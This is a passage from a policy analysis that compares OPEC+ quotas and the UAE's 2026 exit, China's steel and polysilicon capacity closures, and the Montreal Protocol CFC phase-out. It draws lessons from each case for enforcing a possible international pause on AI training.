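| Months in which output exceeded the quota | 77% | 43% |
| Months in which it did so by more than 10% | 28% | 5% |
| Share of each quota change that members carried out | 29% | 45% |
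| Months in which the quota was more than the member could produce | 25% (from 2003) | 37% |

Part of the improvement came from members that could not have exceeded their quotas. Venezuela's quota, for example, was above its total capacity in every month of the later period in which it had one. Iraq had the capacity to exceed its quota and did so in 81 per cent of months. The UAE exceeded its quota in 69 per cent of months, but by only 2 per cent on average, and it carried out quota changes in full. Its quota therefore reduced its output, which gave it a reason to leave that a member ignoring its quota would mostly lack.

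Quotas also seem to work better in a crisis. In *Oil Market Stabilization*, Almutairi, Pierru and Smith modelled the oil price without OPEC+'s output adjustments. They found that the adjustments had almost no effect on the average price between 2017 and the pandemic, but raised it by $35.70 a barrel from May 2020 to August 2021. Two of the three work at a Saudi research centre, which has an interest in showing that OPEC is useful. But Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad (2017), in *On quota violations of OPEC members*, found a similar pattern in data from 1995 to 2007. In good times members were short of capacity and could not cheat much, and in bad times the quota system restrained them. Memory-chip makers, too, cut output only when they were losing money.

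### How the UAE outgrew its quota

The UAE's capacity grew by nearly 40 per cent in six years to 4.85 million barrels a day, The National reported, which implies a starting point of about 3.5 million. The newspaper credited a $150 billion spending plan by the state oil company, ADNOC, which has approved more than one plan of that size. ADNOC adopted the first in November 2022, when it also brought forward its target of 5 million barrels a day from 2030 to 2027. Halabi, Itayim and Calik, writing for the energy news service Argus, date a $150 billion plan to 2026–30, too late to have paid for the earlier growth.

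The other members raised the UAE's baseline several times, but always by less than it wanted.

| Date of decision | What the members agreed | UAE output allowed before extra voluntary cuts (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Baseline set at October 2018 output | 3.17, less the 23 per cent cut |
| July 2021 | UAE blocked a wider deal, asked for a baseline of 3.8 and accepted less | 3.50 baseline from May 2022 |
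| June 2023 | An extra 0.2 for 2024 | 3.22 |
| June 2024 | An extra 0.3 for 2025, phased in | 3.52 |

Once the UAE had won a higher baseline in the 2021 compromise, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait got increases too. The five baselines rose by about 1.6 million barrels a day in total, and the UAE received about a fifth of that. By March 2026 the UAE's actual target was 3.41 million barrels a day, 70 per cent of the capacity it claimed, because it was still carrying out some voluntary cuts.

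A cartel member does better to comply when δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P), and this formula gives a rough idea of how the new wells changed the UAE's incentives. The next table assumes that oil sells for $70 a barrel, that each extra million barrels a day lowers the price by 5 per cent, and that a Saudi price war would halve the price to $35. It ignores operating costs, which are small for existing wells.

| | Capacity 3.5 million barrels a day | Capacity 4.85 million barrels a day |
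|---|---|---|
| Idle under a quota of 3.41 million | 0.09 million | 1.44 million |
| C: yearly revenue under the quota | $87 billion | $87 billion |
| D: revenue in a year of full output | $89 billion | $115 billion |
| P: revenue in a year of price war | $45 billion | $62 billion |
| Discount factor needed for compliance | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Price below which leaving would lose money | $68 | $49 |

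By breaking its quota, the UAE could gain $28 billion in the first year with the new wells, but would have gained almost nothing without them. The threat of a price war could still keep it in the group if its discount factor were above 0.53, as it would be for a government that cares about the next few years. But Saudi Arabia would have to keep the price below $49, at great cost to itself, because at any higher price the UAE would earn more outside the group than it had earned under its quota.

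### War, the Saudi rift and the date of the exit

The UAE announced its departure on 28 April 2026, three days before it took effect. Under OPEC's statute, a withdrawal takes effect at the start of the next calendar year, and Qatar and Angola had each left on 1 January.

The quota was not holding back any oil at the time. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran at the end of February, and the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, was largely closed. According to Halabi and colleagues, the UAE produced 1.9 million barrels a day in March, 1.5 million below its target. Saudi output had fallen from 10.9 million to 7 million, so Saudi Arabia could not flood the market in reply. The war therefore made leaving much safer. Oil prices hardly reacted to the news, and energy minister Suhail Al Mazrouei said that the UAE had chosen the date to avoid a severe effect on prices.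 The war had also damaged the UAE's tourism and trade, so it would need oil revenue more once exports recovered.

Relations with Saudi Arabia had been worsening for other reasons. The two governments disagreed over Yemen, Sudan and Israel, and Halabi and colleagues report that the UAE was also considering suspending its membership of the Arab League. Daniel Sternoff, an energy specialist at Columbia University, told Axios (*UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production*) that the UAE felt the United States, Israel and France had been better allies during the war than its neighbours. Al Mazrouei denied that the decision had anything to do with other members. But a political quarrel can be enough to make a member leave. Qatar left OPEC in 2019 while Saudi Arabia and the UAE were blockading it, although it had no comparable dispute over its quota.

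The dispute over baselines began before the war, and the expansion plan made it worse each year, but it does not explain why the UAE left when it did. Consultants were already assessing every member's capacity for the new 2027 baselines, and if the UAE had only wanted a higher quota, it could have waited for the results. Halabi and colleagues think it wanted the freedom to change its output without asking anyone.

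Falling demand may also have mattered. Jorge León of the consultancy Rystad Energy told JPT (*UAE To Exit OPEC After 60 Years, Citing New Market Reality*, 2026) that producers with low production costs see less point in waiting their turn under a quota when demand is close to its peak. In the formula, a shrinking market works like a lower discount factor because it reduces the value of the later periods in which restraint would pay. Most likely, the new capacity gave the UAE a reason to leave, and the war and the rift made it easier to do so in 2026.

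### Output and the group since May

OPEC's secondary sources put UAE output at 3.92 million barrels a day in September 2026, 15 per cent more than in February. That was 470,000 more than its quota would have allowed, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The International Energy Agency estimated 4.4 million for the same month. ADNOC called the data wrong but gave no figures of its own. The two estimates differ by about 480,000 barrels a day, slightly more than the 470,000 excess, so monitors relying on them could be sure that the UAE was over its old quota but not by how much.

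Analysts disagree about how much of the increase came from leaving OPEC. Rystad's Rahul Choudhary said leaving had clearly helped. Richard Bronze of the consultancy Energy Aspects gave more credit to the UAE's willingness to take risks to restart exports during the war. The UAE moved oil past the strait by transferring it from ship to ship, and since June it has produced more than it did before the war. Both explanations may be true, because a member at its quota could have taken the same risks but could not have openly sold the last 470,000 barrels.

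OPEC's share of world crude output could fall from 35 to 31 per cent without the UAE, according to American government figures reported by the Times of Oman (*Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%*, 2026). Saudi Arabia now has to make more of any future cut itself. Colgan told DW (*Why UAE's OPEC exit is a blow to Saudi Arabia*, 2026) that OPEC might fall apart, though he expected Saudi Arabia to try to hold it together.

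The remaining members have since argued over the capacity assessment that was meant to settle such disputes. The American consultants DeGolyer and MacNaughton spent two years on it (Hürriyet Daily News, *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*, 2026). Iraq rejected its preliminary figure of 4.9 million barrels a day as too low, and Kazakhstan also objected to its figure. The group could not agree on new baselines on 29 November (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, 2026). It kept its existing targets, asked for more talks with the consultants by the end of March, and postponed the decision to June 2027 unless the market allows an earlier meeting.

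Iraq wants a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, a million more than the consultants think it can produce. Gulf Times (*Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash*, 2026) reported on 30 November that an official had told Reuters Iraq was leaning towards suspending its membership and would no longer hold back its expansion plans. Iraq's oil ministry then denied that it was considering either suspension or departure (Lee, *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment*, 2026). The threat may be a bargaining move, but the UAE's exit has made it more believable.

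### Does investment break agreements?

Economists have studied many cartels besides OPEC, and Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year while others lasted for a decade or longer. Cheating ended some, but more often cartels struggled to deal with new competitors or to adapt their terms when conditions changed. Many price wars began as disputes over the new terms. Cartels that had a way of renegotiating were more likely to survive.

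The UAE's case fits this account well. It complied fairly closely with its quota, asked openly for better terms, and left when it no longer thought the terms were worth having. An agreement has to adapt to investment, among other changes, and members can invest strategically. In Ghoddusi and colleagues' model, members build spare capacity to bargain for a higher quota, and weigh this against the risk of punishment if they use it. Firms in Osborne and Pitchik's model overbuild for the same reason. Evidence from other members is more mixed.

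| Member | Capacity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Growing fast | Left in 2026 |
| Iraq | Expansion planned | Demands a much higher quota |
| Kazakhstan | Growing | 22 per cent above its target in March 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Largest idle capacity, expansion shelved | Stays and leads the group |
| Kuwait | Some idle capacity | Stays |
| Angola | Shrinking | Left in 2024 after losing part of its quota |
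| Qatar | Little change in oil | Left in 2019 during the blockade |

Angola and Qatar left OPEC without having invested much, while Saudi Arabia has stayed with more idle wells than any other member. Saudi Arabia's market share is large enough that holding back its own output noticeably raises the price, and it stopped adding idle capacity when it shelved a plan to expand from 12 to 13 million barrels a day. The three members with growing capacity or plans to expand have all pushed against their quotas, which suggests that continuing to build does more damage to the agreement than owning idle capacity does. But seven countries are too few to settle the question, and a government may also invest because it expects to leave.

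Foreign companies led by Chevron paid for the expansion of Kazakhstan's largest field, Tengiz, and the government says it cannot simply order them to produce less.

### Building through a pause

If an AI pause allowed each developer to train with only as many chips as it owned on a past date, that date would serve the same purpose as OPEC's October 2018 baseline. New chips would strain that limit much faster than new wells strained OPEC's quotas. After six years, the UAE's quota was 70 per cent of its capacity. If chip deliveries continued at their present rate, the installed stock would grow by about 80 per cent in a year. At that rate, a developer that kept its share of deliveries could train with only 70 per cent of its chips after about six months and 38 per cent after two years.

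Developers could tolerate the limit for longer than these figures suggest, because surplus chips can still earn money by serving users, while surplus wells earn nothing. That would change if the price of inference fell far enough. But owners lose more by leaving chips unused than by leaving oil in the ground, because chips are out of date within a few years and oil can be sold in a better year.

Negotiators could try to discourage building by refusing to count capacity built after the pause began. OPEC+ did this with its 2018 baseline, but the UAE kept investing, expecting to renegotiate. It won increases in 2021, 2023 and 2024, so its investment partly paid off even under the quota. If a group never revises its terms, it is likely to lose the members that have built most, but revising them in proportion to capacity rewards those members for building. A limit on construction would avoid this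 choice, at least for plants not yet started. A single cap on the size of any training run would also avoid it, because there would be no shares to argue over, although the owners of the largest idle clusters would still press for a higher cap.

Much like the UAE with its new wells, a government that had helped pay for new fabs would want them used. If China kept building while the others stopped, it would have a stronger claim at each review. It would also have less to fear from the pause collapsing, just as the new wells lowered the oil price below which the UAE would lose money by leaving, from $68 to $49.

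A company cannot leave a pause that its own government enforces, so it would lobby for a higher limit or move its new data centres to a country outside the agreement. Foreign owners of a data centre could also make it hard for the host government to keep its promises, as the Chevron-led group has in Kazakhstan.

A country can leave an agreement, and may do so when the other members cannot respond. The UAE gave three days' notice that it was leaving OPEC, at a time when Saudi Arabia could not export enough oil to start a price war. A blockade of Taiwan could create a similar opportunity in AI by cutting off most new advanced chips. The country with the most chips already installed could then resume training, and its rivals could not quickly catch up.

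## Steel and polysilicon in China: a government closes its own surplus plants

A steel mill cannot leave its government's jurisdiction the way the UAE left an agreement. China makes about half the world's steel, and in 2016 its government ordered provinces and mills to close surplus plants. In 2025 the country's makers of polysilicon, the purified silicon that goes into solar panels, tried to finance plant closures themselves. An AI pause would depend on similar efforts, because each government that signed would have to make its own companies and regions comply.

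### The closures of 2016 and 2017

Chinese mills could make about 1.2 billion tonnes of steel a year at the start of 2016, but made 804 million in 2015, Economic Times reported. In February 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of closing 100–150 million tonnes of capacity within five years, according to Steel Technology's *China details plan to combat steel overcapacity* (2016). The council also banned new steel projects and told local governments to deal with "zombie" mills, many of which had stopped making steel but never formally shut.

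Kallanish's *China NDRC confirms capacity reduction target* (2016) reported that the central planning agency divided the closures among 30 provinces and the large state-owned steelmakers. The goal for 2016 was to close 45 million tonnes of steel capacity. Officials at a briefing by China's State Council (2016) said that the provinces and companies had closed 21 million tonnes by the end of July and that progress was uneven. The government sent out inspectors, and the other 24 million tonnes closed within three months. Closures for the year totaled 65 million tonnes, according to SteelOrbis' *State Council* (2017).

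The government also set up a 100 billion yuan fund (about $15 billion) to resettle workers who lost their jobs in steel and coal. It divided the first 27.6 billion yuan among the provinces based on how much capacity each had to close, how many workers it had to resettle and how poor it was, according to a report in the company newspaper of the steelmaker TISCO (2016). Provinces that beat their targets would earn a bonus. By the government's count, 700,000 workers left the two industries in 2016, so the first payment averaged about 39,500 yuan ($6,000) per worker.

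Paying provinces for each tonne of capacity they closed gave them a reason to start with whatever was cheapest to shut. In 2015 steel capacity exceeded output by about 400 million tonnes, so the provinces could have met even the highest target without closing a plant that was making steel. Steel prices rose by 40 per cent in 2016 (Fortune 2016), and many idle mills restarted. Output rose slightly that year, to 808 million tonnes.

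A second campaign did remove working plants. Hundreds of small companies melted scrap in induction furnaces, which are cheap but give little control over the quality of the steel. Most were illegal, so no official capacity figures existed. S&P Global reported estimates of 80–120 million tonnes of capacity and 30–50 million tonnes of output, which traders said official output figures excluded. In January 2017 the central government ordered the provinces to list unlawful producers, including any that had restarted closed plants, and set a deadline of 30 June (S&P Global (2017)). One company in Jiangsu had to seal ten furnaces and promise never to run them again. More than 600 companies with 120 million tonnes of capacity had shut by June, according to Asian Metal's *120 million tons of substandard steel products capacity prohibited*.

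This is good evidence that a determined government can find and shut hundreds of plants whose owners want to keep them open. But those owners were small private firms with little political protection, and the registered mills were happy to take their customers.

### More steel from fewer mills

China's commerce ministry later put the closures since 2016 at more than 150 million tonnes. The output figures in the table come from official statistics. The 2015 capacity figure comes from the Chinese steel association, and the later capacity figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that monitors the industry.

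| Year | Output (million tonnes) | Capacity (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 804 | 1,200 |
| 2020 | 1,053 | – |
| 2021 | 1,033 | 1,147 |
| 2023 | 1,019 | 1,142 |
| 2025 | about 960 | 1,136 |

Steel output rose by 249 million tonnes between 2015 and 2020. Perhaps 30–50 million tonnes of that increase came from builders switching from induction furnaces, whose steel official figures had missed, to registered mills. The rest came from new mills and from existing mills producing more.

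The closures alone would have left about 1,050 million tonnes of capacity. The OECD's figure for 2021 is almost 100 million tonnes higher, so companies seem to have rebuilt about two-thirds of what they closed. This is a rough estimate because the two organisations may count capacity differently.

### Replacing old mills with new ones

Companies could still build new mills if they retired old capacity. The first rules, in 2014, required them to retire 1.25 tonnes of old capacity for each new tonne in regions with strict air-pollution controls and one tonne elsewhere, according to Caixin Global's *China's New Steel Rules Test Limits of Industrial Decarbonization* (2026). In 2021 the government raised the requirement to 1.5 tonnes in those regions and 1.25 elsewhere. On paper, every new mill would then reduce total capacity.

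The reduction "proved elusive", according to OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*, partly because many of the retired plants were idle or barely running. Zhang (2024), writing for S&P Global, estimated that capacity grew by 42 million tonnes in 2019 and 15 million in 2020. From 2021 to August 2024, companies opened 153 million tonnes and closed 133 million, or 0.87 tonnes closed for every tonne opened. Some of the closures matched to this new capacity may have come before 2021.

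At a ratio of 1.25, a swap avoids adding real capacity only if at least 80 per cent of the retired plant was working. New mills can also exceed their design capacity, and if they run 20 per cent above it, 96 per cent of the retired plant must have been working. Traders told Zhang that many mills could reach 150 per cent of design capacity by using more scrap and better technology. The traders put China's true capacity at 1.25–1.3 billion tonnes in mid-2024, 110–160 million more than the OECD's figure. Outsiders' uncertainty about China's capacity is therefore about as large as the capacity the whole campaign removed.

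The rules were meant to clear out weak mills, but they also gave old mills a resale value. According to BigMint (2024), owners who were losing money held on to their mills in the hope that another company would buy the capacity in order to retire it. In August 2024, only 1.3 per cent of 247 blast-furnace mills were making a profit.

The industry ministry suspended new swaps that month and issued tougher rules in May 2026. According to SMM's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules* (2026), the minimum ratio is now 1.5 everywhere, or 1.25 in mergers, and after two years separate companies will no longer be able to trade capacity. The rules also limit the induction furnaces that stainless-steel makers may install, so that they can't add steelmaking capacity under the name of alloy melting. This suggests the ministry still expects companies to try to evade the limits nine years after the crackdown.

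The government has had more success with direct limits on steel output. S&P's Chinese ratings business notes that the government ordered national cuts in 2021 and 2022 and planned more for 2025–26. Mills made almost 12 per cent more steel in the first half of 2021 than a year earlier, but then cut back so much that output for the full year fell 3 per cent. A property slump and electricity shortages also contributed to the fall. Since then, weak demand has made it hard to tell whether the limits have any effect.

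### Why provinces and banks kept mills open

A steel mill may be the largest employer in its city, and local governments keep part of the tax that factories pay on their sales, including sales to other provinces. When a mill closes, even an unprofitable one, the local government loses that income and has to deal with the laid-off workers. It gains little from a healthier national industry.

Suppose, using invented figures, that closing a mill raises the profits of all other Chinese mills by 100 million yuan a year and costs the local province 30 million in lost tax and support for workers. If the province has 5 per cent of the industry, its own mills gain only 5 million. The province will keep the mill open unless the central government pays it at least 25 million, although the country as a whole would gain 70 million from the closure. The resettlement fund covered some of this kind of shortfall,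 but the central government also had to use inspectors and put political pressure on provincial leaders.

Banks also lose when a mill closes. Say a mill owes 1 billion yuan and its land and equipment would fetch 300 million. If the bank forces it into bankruptcy, it must report a loss of 700 million. If it lends the mill another 50 million to pay a year's interest, the loan appears sound and the bank reports no loss, though it now has 1.05 billion at risk. A manager who expects to move to another job soon will prefer to lend. In 2013 guidance, the State Council warned that surplus plants were adding to banks' bad loans, but there is little evidence of how much banks slowed closures after 2016.

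Local governments have continued to support steel. OECD's *International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying* counted 59 new provincial and municipal subsidy programmes in 2025. Some paid mills based on output or sales, and others offered cheap credit without requiring closures. That year's national plan banned new capacity but also set a target of about 4 per cent annual growth in the industry's value added, as MNI's *China Sets 4% Steel Growth Goal, Bans New Capacity* reported. Provincial officials could reasonably have read the target as permission to help their mills.

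### The Global Forum and China's withdrawal

Closing mills in one country helps producers everywhere, so China wanted other countries to share the work. The G20 group of large economies set up the 33-member Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity in 2016. In 2017 the forum's members agreed to remove subsidies that distort the market and to share data on their closures. The agreement was not legally binding, according to SteelOrbis' *EUROFER comments on results of Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity*.

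In October 2019 China refused to extend the Forum beyond its three-year term. According to the South China Morning Post's *China says it has done more than its share to cut steel*, the commerce ministry argued that China was the only member with a mandatory target and had found new work for 280,000 steelworkers. The ministry also claimed that China's closures amounted to 114 per cent of the net reduction in world capacity, which implies that the rest of the world added about 18 million tonnes. Other members complained that China's output kept rising, and it had risen by more than 8 per cent in the first nine months of 2019.

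Both complaints were fair. China measured its contribution by the plants it had closed, while the other members cared about how much steel it made. Most of them kept the Forum going without China, the country with the most capacity. They still meet, and in October 2025 they were working on a framework for joint action.

World capacity has since grown, even though China's fell slightly between 2021 and 2025, according to the OECD. India added 41 million tonnes in those years, almost four times the Chinese reduction. Chinese companies also build mills in other countries, sometimes with state support, and take part in more than half of the world's planned cross-border steel investment. When demand in China fell, Chinese mills sold more abroad, and exports reached a record 131 million tonnes in 2025.

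The OECD defines excess capacity as capacity minus demand. It put the world's excess steel capacity at 640 million tonnes in 2025 and expected 745 million by 2028. The excess is growing faster than the OECD expected. Silva (2026), in *Global steel excess capacity could exceed 700 million tonnes by the end*, reports the OECD's November warning that it could pass 700 million in 2026. World capacity grew at an annual rate of 88 million tonnes in the first half of 2026, the fastest since 2013, and China was again adding plants.

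### The polysilicon buy-out

Chinese companies could make 3.2 million tonnes of polysilicon a year in 2024, about twice what the world needed in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Polysilicon Makers Band Together to Curb Overcapacity* (2025). Prices fell below the cost of production. In 2025 the government began a campaign against "involution", its term for price competition so intense that everyone loses.

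The largest producers had been discussing a rescue since early 2024. They planned a joint company that would buy surplus plants, take over the debts of weaker firms and coordinate the industry's output (Caixin Global's *China's Polysilicon Majors Plan to Bail Out Rest of Glut-Stricken Industry* (2025)). Lenders supported the idea, probably because the buyers would take over loans that the weaker firms could not repay. The surviving producers, rather than the state, would pay for the closures and recover the cost by charging more. In steel, the state had paid to resettle workers.

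pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026) reported that six producers intended to raise about 50 billion yuan to buy and idle a third of the country's capacity. That comes to roughly 47,000 yuan for each tonne of annual capacity. The six owned nearly 2.5 million tonnes and everyone else about 0.7 million. A third of the industry is about 1.07 million tonnes, so even if the six had bought out every rival, they would still have had to idle about 15 per cent of their own plants. They would have had to agree on whose.

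Nine producers and the industry association registered the company, Beijing Guanghe Qiancheng Technology, in December 2025 with capital of 3 billion yuan. At the planned price, that would buy only 2 per cent of Chinese capacity unless the company also borrowed money. Howe reported for Reuters that it was unclear whether the company had concrete plans to buy and shut plants. Polysilicon futures had risen by 85 per cent since June, although the company had not yet bought any plants.

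On 6 January 2026 the competition regulator summoned the association and the main producers. According to Trivium China (2026), the regulator told them not to coordinate production or sales to influence prices, not to divide the market according to each firm's contribution to the company, and not to exchange information on costs and pricing plans. The producers had to submit a corrected plan by 20 January. The association had described the scheme as following government guidance, but support from one part of the government did not protect the companies from another. American AI developers who relied on a cabinet secretary's informal approval of a joint pause could make the same mistake.

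The restrictions also removed most of what would have kept the producers cooperating. Without output quotas, no producer could know how much the others would cut, and without cost data they could not easily agree on a fair price for a plant. By the simplest formula for price cartels, eight equal firms need a discount factor of 0.88 to sustain restraint, compared with 0.67 for the three memory makers.

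Since January the producers and the government have tried other methods:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| February | Tongwei, the largest producer, planned to buy a rival, Qinghai Lihao | None unless the buyer closes plants |
| July | Government published mandatory energy limits for polysilicon plants | May force about half of capacity to refit or close |
| August | Eight producers pledged not to sell below a standard measure of cost | None directly |
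| September | Regulators introduced common cost-accounting rules | Helps them to police sales below cost |
| October | Eight producers discussed a price floor and output cuts | None yet |

The estimate for the energy limits comes from analysts quoted by the financial news site CFi. The site also reported that prices had been falling since January and that producers held about 270,000 tonnes of stock in August. That is roughly two months of world demand. *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders to sign fair pricing* (Willis, 2026) reports the August pledge, which sets a minimum price but does not require anyone to produce less. If the minimum is above the market price, firms that keep to it will accumulate even more stock.

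The joint company does not appear to have closed any plant. The eight producers were still only discussing cuts when they met in Hangzhou on 11 October, according to *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026). The energy limits look more promising because the government can enforce them plant by plant, without agreement among competitors. But an owner can also meet them by refitting a plant instead of closing it, which would lower production costs and might not reduce output.

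### Limiting chips in place of furnaces

A training cap would in some ways be easier to enforce than China's steel closures, because a country has far fewer very large data centres than China had induction furnaces, and they are much harder to hide. But steel inspectors could see that a sealed furnace was making no steel, while a data centre under a training cap would still be running inference.

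Local officials who had given a data centre or fab land, cheap power or tax relief would have the same reasons to protect it as they would a steel mill. China's AI chip industry is still small, but provinces want to attract it, and the central government would be asking them to restrain a growing industry instead of a shrinking one. If it gave in to the provinces, foreign governments might be unable to tell whether it had failed to enforce the cap or had never meant to.

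Letting owners replace old chips would create the same problem as steel swaps, but worse. Suppose an operator must retire 1.5 old chips for each new one, and a new chip does four times as much work as an old one. Each swap would reduce the number of chips but add 2.5 old chips' worth of compute, or four if the retired chips were broken or in storage. The rule would have to count computing operations instead of chips, and give no credit for chips that had not been in use.

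Closing steel mills raised the price of steel in 2016, so the remaining owners ran their plants harder and built new ones wherever the rules allowed. In the same way, a limit on the production of new AI chips would raise the price of chips made outside the limit, which would make it more profitable to build a fab in a country that had not signed the agreement.

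## CFC plants: paying producers to close under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. When members of an agreement limit production, a country outside it can profit by building replacement plants, so the treaty restricts trade with non-members. Since the early 1990s its richer members have also paid poorer ones to stop making the controlled chemicals. Every country has now ratified the treaty, and reported CFC production has fallen almost to zero. But from about 2013 illegal producers made large amounts of one CFC, and scientists did not report it until five years later.

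### How the treaty cut production

The treaty limited each industrialised country's CFC production to a share of its 1986 output and lowered that share over time. The original terms required these countries to halve production by 1999 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 29 November*, 1999). Scientific panels reviewed the evidence every few years, and members tightened the schedule until industrialised countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996. In an evaluation for the World Bank, *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, Kelly (2004) considers these reviews a key factor in the treaty's success.

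The *Montreal Protocol* also made an allowance for unfinished factories. Article 2 let an industrialised country add a new plant's output to its 1986 baseline if the plant was under construction or contract before 16 September 1987, the day the first governments signed. The country's laws had to provide for the plant before 1987, and the owner had to finish it by the end of 1990. The clause mainly benefited the Soviet Union, which had new plants in its five-year plan.

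Developing countries got ten more years. Their baseline was their average output in 1995–97. They had to freeze production at that level in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

Members could not trade CFCs, or goods containing them, with non-members. Kelly explains that non-members would otherwise have had a reason to expand production. The rule had a strong effect in China. Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* describes a dispute among ministries over whether to join. The ministry responsible for refrigerator makers wanted to join because refrigerators containing CFCs would otherwise lose their export markets. The chemical ministry worried that factories it had recently built would have to close.

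China and India refused to join until rich countries agreed to pay. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the "incremental costs" of giving up a chemical, meaning the extra cost over carrying on as before. Seven donor and seven recipient countries oversee it. Kelly reports that by 2004 the Fund had approved $1.48 billion for projects in 134 countries.

The rules still let industrialised countries produce CFCs, up to 10 per cent of their baseline, to supply developing countries. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, members worried in 1998 that these exports would replace the output that developing countries were about to give up.

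### The closure agreements with China and India

The Fund at first paid for individual factory projects, while China's production kept growing. In 1996 production was 94 per cent above China's own target. The Fund then offered to pay for closing a whole industry if national output fell each year. In 1999 it reached agreements with China, worth $150 million, and India, worth $82 million.

Under China's plan, the government set a national production quota and lowered it every year. Producers could sell their quotas to other CFC makers or to the government. They could also bid each year for closure money by naming a price per kilogram, and the government accepted the lowest bids until the money ran out. According to World Bank (2014), the Bank tied grant payments to results, and inspectors certified that owners had dismantled the old equipment.

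Bidding alone could have rewarded the owners of idle plants, as the steel closures did, because those owners lose least by closing. But the quota was falling, so even if the government paid to close an idle plant, output still had to fall somewhere else.

India's agreement followed four years of bargaining. Indian companies wanted $450 million and donors offered $40 million, according to India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection*. By the final meeting in Beijing, India had lowered its own demand from $250 million to $101 million and donors had raised their offer to $59 million, Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reported. India was to receive $12 million at once, $22 million over the next two years and $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009, so well over half the money was to come in later years. The World Bank's project document, *India* (2001), provides for annual quotas and independent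 audits.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly CFC output before the agreement | about 50,000 tonnes | about 23,000 tonnes |
| Payment | $150 million | $82 million |
| Payment per tonne of yearly output | $3,000 | about $3,600 |
| End of production | July 2007 | August 2008 |
| Time ahead of the treaty deadline | 2½ years | 17 months |

The treaty alone would have let India make about 23,000 tonnes a year until the end of 2004, 11,500 in 2005 and 2006, 3,450 from 2007 to 2009 and nothing from 2010. The agreements added annual quotas between these steps. China's output fell from 55,000 tonnes at its 1998 peak to about 550, according to a 2007 UN press release reproduced by Global Policy Forum. The remainder was probably for medical inhalers, which the treaty exempted for longer. India stopped on 1 August 2008, according to Garima.

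Russia received money from other sources. In 1998 it had nearly half of the world's remaining CFC capacity, and UNEP's *Report of the 10th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records a World Bank initiative to shut its plants.

These results are good evidence that payments tied to a falling quota can close factories on schedule. They are weaker evidence about the price of closing them, because by 1999 rich countries had stopped buying CFCs, and Indian and Chinese producers were giving up a product with a shrinking market and a legal end date.

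### Why the largest producers accepted the limits

Companies in rich countries received nothing from the Multilateral Fund, but DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs, still came to support the treaty. It endorsed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop production. DuPont was developing substitutes that it expected to sell at higher prices. A company that switched alone would have lost customers to rivals still selling cheap CFCs, but a limit on every company would create a market for the substitutes.

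Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, attributes much of the treaty's success to this match between regulation and commercial interest. Producers in rich countries had reason to invest in new chemicals and to support paying for other countries to switch, since the switch would win them customers. Producers in developing countries had fewer substitutes to sell, and their governments asked for money and technology instead. India's four CFC makers were expected to spend their $82 million on developing alternatives.

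The substitutes for CFCs also caused problems. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do less damage to ozone than CFCs but still destroy some, so the protocol's members later agreed to phase them out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate.

A fab owner under an AI pause would be in a position somewhat like DuPont's, because the same production lines can make processors for phones and ordinary servers, though at lower margins. An AI developer would have only its existing models to sell. CFC producers came to support the limits because the limits gave them a more profitable product to sell, and an AI pause would not do that for either fab owners or developers.

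### Illegal CFC-11 after 2012

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to blow insulating foam. The foam releases the gas slowly over decades, so old buildings and refrigerators hold a large store of it. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, and scientists expected emissions to fall as this store ran down.

Researchers can estimate CFC-11 emissions from the gas's concentration in the air. Chemical processes in the upper atmosphere destroy CFC-11 after an average of about 57.5 years, so without emissions its concentration would fall by about 1.7 per cent a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by only 0.8 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about 0.9 per cent of the gas each year. From 2014 to 2018 it fell by 0.5 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about 1.2 per cent. The total amount in the air had shrunk by about 6 per cent between the two periods, so emissions had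 risen by roughly a quarter.

The fuller calculation, in Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, also found that emissions had risen, from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–12 to 67,000 in 2014–16, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. A change in air circulation could also have slowed the decline in atmospheric CFC-11, and in the team's models it might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

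Two other observations made new emissions a more likely explanation. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, which the models could not reproduce with constant emissions. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air that arrived in autumn with extra CFC-11 also carried industrial gases typical of eastern Asia, and this pattern appeared only after 2012. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely cause, because the share of its CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years.

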